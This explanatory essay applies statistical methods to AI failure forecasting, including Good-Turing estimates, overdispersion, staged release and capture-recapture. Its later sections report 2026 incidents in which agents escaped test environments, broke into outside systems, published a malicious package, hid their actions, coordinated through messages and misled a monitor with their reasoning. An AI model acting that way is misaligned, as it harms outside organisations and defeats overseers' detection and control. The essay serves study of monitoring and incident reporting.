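Suppose that reviewers read 100,000 conversations and find seven kinds of failure exactly once each, along with others that they find more often. Now take out one conversation and ask whether it shows a kind of failure that is absent from the other 99,999. That is true only of the seven conversations with the one-off failures. A conversation picked at random therefore has a 7 in 100,000 chance of showing something that the rest do not, and the next conversation should have about the same chance:

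chance of a new kind ≈ (kinds seen exactly once)/(conversations read)

The algebra gives the same result. If kind j appears in a share p_j of conversations, the chance that it is missing from m − 1 conversations and appears in the next one is p_j(1 − p_j)^(m−1). The expected number of kinds seen exactly once in m conversations is the sum of m × p_j(1 − p_j)^(m−1) over all kinds. Dividing this by m gives the sum of the first expression over all kinds. The formula strictly applies after m − 1 conversations rather than m, but with 100,000 conversations the difference is negligible.

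In a billion further conversations, about 70,000 should show a kind of failure that the reviewers never saw. This estimate is based on only seven one-off failures, so the 95% range is wide, roughly 28,000 to 144,000. If the reviewers had found no one-off failures, the estimate would be zero, but by the same reasoning as the rule of three, the true figure could still be as high as 30,000.

The estimate works without knowing how many kinds of failure exist, but it assumes that the conversations are independent random draws from the same source as future ones, that each shows at most one kind of failure, and that reviewers recognise every failure they read. Reviewers would have missed GPT-4o's sycophancy unless they regarded flattery as a failure. The estimate also depends on how they separate kinds of failure. If they treat an invented court case and an invented medical study as two kinds,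 they will count more one-offs than if they call both fabrication. An automated audit can supply the count of one-offs only if it can detect a kind of failure that appears once.

The 70,000 conversations could involve thousands of different failures or a handful that each occur about 10,000 times. A related formula, which Good and George Toulmin published in 1956, predicts the number of different new kinds in t times as many further conversations:

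new kinds ≈ N₁t − N₂t² + N₃t³ − …

Here N₁ is the number of kinds seen once, N₂ the number seen twice, and so on. If seven kinds appeared once, three twice and one three times, another 100,000 conversations should reveal about five new kinds. For a billion conversations, t is 10,000 and the formula gives about a trillion new kinds, which is absurd. The formula is reliable only until the sample has about doubled. Extreme value forecasts don't predict new kinds of failure either, because they extend the scores for a kind that the tester has already chosen.

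### Failures that strike together

Chatbot users rely on the same few models, so one faulty update can cause incidents for all of them on the same day.

Suppose a chatbot causes about 10 incidents on an ordinary day, but on one day in 100 a faulty update causes 9,000 more. The long-run average is 100 a day. A developer who forecasts 100 incidents a day will be right about the yearly total but wrong about every single day, because 99 days out of 100 will usually have between 4 and 17 incidents and the other will have about 9,000.

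Statisticians call this overdispersion, meaning that counts vary more than they would if incidents were independent. For rare failures, the variance has two parts:

variance of the daily count = average count + variance of the daily expected count

If the expected count is 100 every day, the second part of the variance is zero and the standard deviation is √100, or 10. In the example, the second part is 0.01 × 0.99 × 9,000², or about 802,000, which raises the standard deviation to about 900. Higher query volume doesn't reduce this variation relative to the average, because a bad update affects the extra queries too.

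A month of observation has a 74% chance of including no bad day, and the developer would then put the average at 10. The number of messages that month hardly matters. For failures that come from updates, the sample size is the number of updates, which is usually small. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness between May 2024 and the withdrawal. If the sycophantic update was one of them, the measured rate of bad updates is one in five, with a 95% interval from 0.5% to 72%.

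### Staged release

The usual protection is staged release, in which a developer gives a new version to a small share of users and expands the release if nothing goes wrong. Suppose an update fails on one message in 100,000 and the chatbot receives three billion messages a day. A full release would then cause 30,000 incidents a day. If users report one incident in 1,000 and the developer notices the problem after ten reports, about 10,000 incidents will happen before the developer notices, however many people have the update. Reaching that number takes eight hours with a full release and 33 days with a release to 1% of users.

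The benefit of releasing an update to 1% of users first comes after the developer has noticed the problem. If withdrawing the update takes two days, a full release causes another 60,000 incidents in that time, and a 1% release causes 600. But a one-week trial with 1% of users would be too short. It would produce only about two reports, and the developer would probably go on to the full release.

A small trial can limit the damage from a bad update only if someone is looking for the right problem during it. OpenAI did not catch the sycophancy in its trial of the GPT-4o update, and recognised it only after two days of full release. The company changed the model's standing instructions late that Sunday and began a full withdrawal on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

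### Misuse methods that spread

Past traffic also stops being a reliable predictor when people learn from one another. Suppose someone finds a way past a model's safeguards that works half the time, and one message in 100 million uses it on the first day. At three billion messages a day, that causes 15 incidents. If use of the method doubles daily, there will be about 15,000 incidents on the eleventh day and 31,000 over all eleven days, compared with the 165 predicted from the first day's rate.

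A larger sample of the first day's traffic would only measure the wrong rate more precisely. Reacting quickly would be more useful, since blocking the method a day earlier would roughly halve the total. For deliberate misuse, worst-query risk is also a better guide than the average failure rate.

When a developer blocks one method, some people will try others. A developer who retests the model only on the old method will therefore overestimate the benefit of the fix. Adaptation also made unsafe behaviour more common in the BLINDSPOT tests.

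There is little public evidence on how quickly developers detect new methods. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had missed a gap in one of its safety classifiers for eleven months, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The gap led the company to revise its assessment of one category of chemical and biological risk. A count of the requests flagged in those months would omit any that passed through the gap.

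### Agents in new settings

Agents can fail in ways that a test of chat replies can't show. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. They also got into a customer's account at the cloud company Modal Labs, according to OECD's *OpenAI Rogue AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face and Modal Labs Customer* (2026), an incident monitor entry that draws on press articles.

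Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs and found six in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems (Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026)). The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. In one run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran.

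Anthropic's count of six incidents in 141,006 runs is a rate of about one in 23,500. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs, or 21% (Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026)). The 95% interval is about 10% to 36%, so chance can't explain the gap, but differences in the test settings can. The institute deliberately allowed internet access, while many of Anthropic's runs may have had no working connection, and Anthropic's runs included other models. The two counts also used different definitions of an incident.

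Anthropic's six runs weren't independent either. Four were repeats of one exercise and attacked the same company, and all six used environments from the same outside partner.

In a later assessment, Anthropic said that its audits before release had not led it to expect misbehaviour this serious. It had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signs about whether it was real and could not be solved within the permitted scope. Anthropic has since built tests based on the incidents. The table shows how often three models misbehaved in those tests.

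| Test | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severely harmful action in a misconfigured exercise | about 80% | about 30% | about 30% |
| Attempt to leave a restricted environment during coding work | 59% | 15% | 0% |
| Attack on a simulated Hugging Face | 0% | 0% | 0% |

All three tests measure how often an agent crosses a boundary to finish a task, but the rate for Mythos 5 ranges from zero to 80%. A developer who ran only the Hugging Face test would have no reason to expect the other results. That test can detect the behaviour, since a model Anthropic had trained to cheat on tasks carried out the attack in 38% of runs.

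### Incidents that nobody noticed or disclosed

A record of past incidents might seem a better basis for forecasts than tests, but it leaves some out:

reported incidents = actual incidents × share detected × share disclosed

The 2026 cases show losses at both steps.

| Incident | Began | Developer found it | Became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems | January | August | September 9 |
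| First of the three Claude incidents that Anthropic found in July | April | July 24 | July 30 |
| OpenAI agents take over a German wiki | mid-May | some weeks before publication | early September |

Anthropic didn't detect the January incident for about seven months, and its first search missed the relevant transcripts. Neither of the two affected organisations it could reach about the July findings had detected the break-ins.

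In the wiki case, OpenAI's agents made more than 15,000 edits to a German coding forum. Employees had known about the incident for weeks, but OpenAI confirmed it only after Reuters reported it, according to Nolan (2026). The company later said it had not disclosed the incident because it was similar to others it had already shared (Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*).

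By the end of July, OpenAI had found that the Hugging Face incident affected more outside organisations than it first reported (ThaiCERT, *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape*, 2026). In August it published a report on agents that had broken into OpenAI's own systems and in some cases tried to hide what they did (Insurance Journal, *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI*, 2026). In September outside researchers traced agents to more websites, including a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher (Fortune, 2026). On some of these sites the agents left messages to help one another with tasks, so one agent's misbehaviour could make another's more likely.

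After finding the January incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. Ecologists use two such searches to estimate how many animals they have missed:

total ≈ (found by first search × found by second search)/(found by both)

The first search found three incidents, and the second found those three and one more. If the searches were independent, the formula would estimate a total of 3 × 4/3 = 4 incidents, with none missing. But Anthropic already knew about all four when it ran the second search. Both searches could also miss the same kind of incident. The second looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that showed them.

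A model's writing can mislead an AI reviewer. One of Anthropic's existing monitors, when run on the Mythos 5 incident, flagged only about 1% of the model's actions because the model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that everything was simulated. Without that reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. The large search found this incident again, which suggests that it was harder to mislead.

Less serious actions are even easier to leave out. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) described cases in which Claude had submitted a sensitive form on a real website or worked around access restrictions, some involving US government sites. Anthropic said the cases found so far had minimal impact and considered them much less severe than the break-ins.

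### Reporting and monitoring

The best evidence that incident reporting helps comes from July. Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began reviewing its own tests, and it found three incidents the next day. It found a fourth while preparing transcripts for METR's planned independent investigation. These are only two examples, but in both, outside pressure led directly to a discovery.

Public counts are less useful for forecasting. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, found 698 incidents of scheming in more than 180,000 transcripts that people had shared on X between October 2025 and March 2026, with a 4.9-fold rise over the period (OraCore's *Rogue AI Incidents 2025–2026*). That is about 0.4% of the shared transcripts, which isn't a failure rate because people are more likely to post a striking conversation than a dull one. The rise could come from worse behaviour,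 wider use of agents or more interest in the subject.

Monitoring could in principle find incidents that nobody reports. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists cases in which agents knowingly exceeded their instructions or hid what they had done. No agent on the list effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case. However, an agent that did erase the evidence would be much less likely to appear on the list.

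Anthropic now uses a classifier that blocks attempts to escape a test environment before the action runs (Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*). Anthropic reports that its new blocking monitors reliably catch the behaviour in the known incidents, but it built them after those incidents. The classifiers that guard its public models against cyberattacks would have blocked all three incidents it tested, but with so few incidents, the true detection rate could be as low as 37% at 95% confidence. These classifiers also flag so much legitimate security work that Anthropic doesn't use them in cybersecurity tests.

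### METR's view of Anthropic's methods

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rated the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings as low. It lists as a limitation that some misalignment may appear only in particular contexts and be harder to find than Anthropic expects. METR reviewed this part of the report in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). METR's best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

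METR's doubt matters because a reassuring result is informative only if a dangerous model would probably have produced a different one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone sees a 10% chance that the risk is high, and that the assessment result is "low" 95% of the time when the risk is low. If the result is also "low" 60% of the time when the risk is high, getting it reduces the 10% only to about 7%. If that 60% were 5% instead, the same result would reduce the 10% to 0.6%.

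The review was fairly light, because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, without the wider access that the company has since promised to independent evaluators. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions. A new model with greater abilities would weaken METR's reason for thinking the risk is low, even if every measured failure rate stayed the same.
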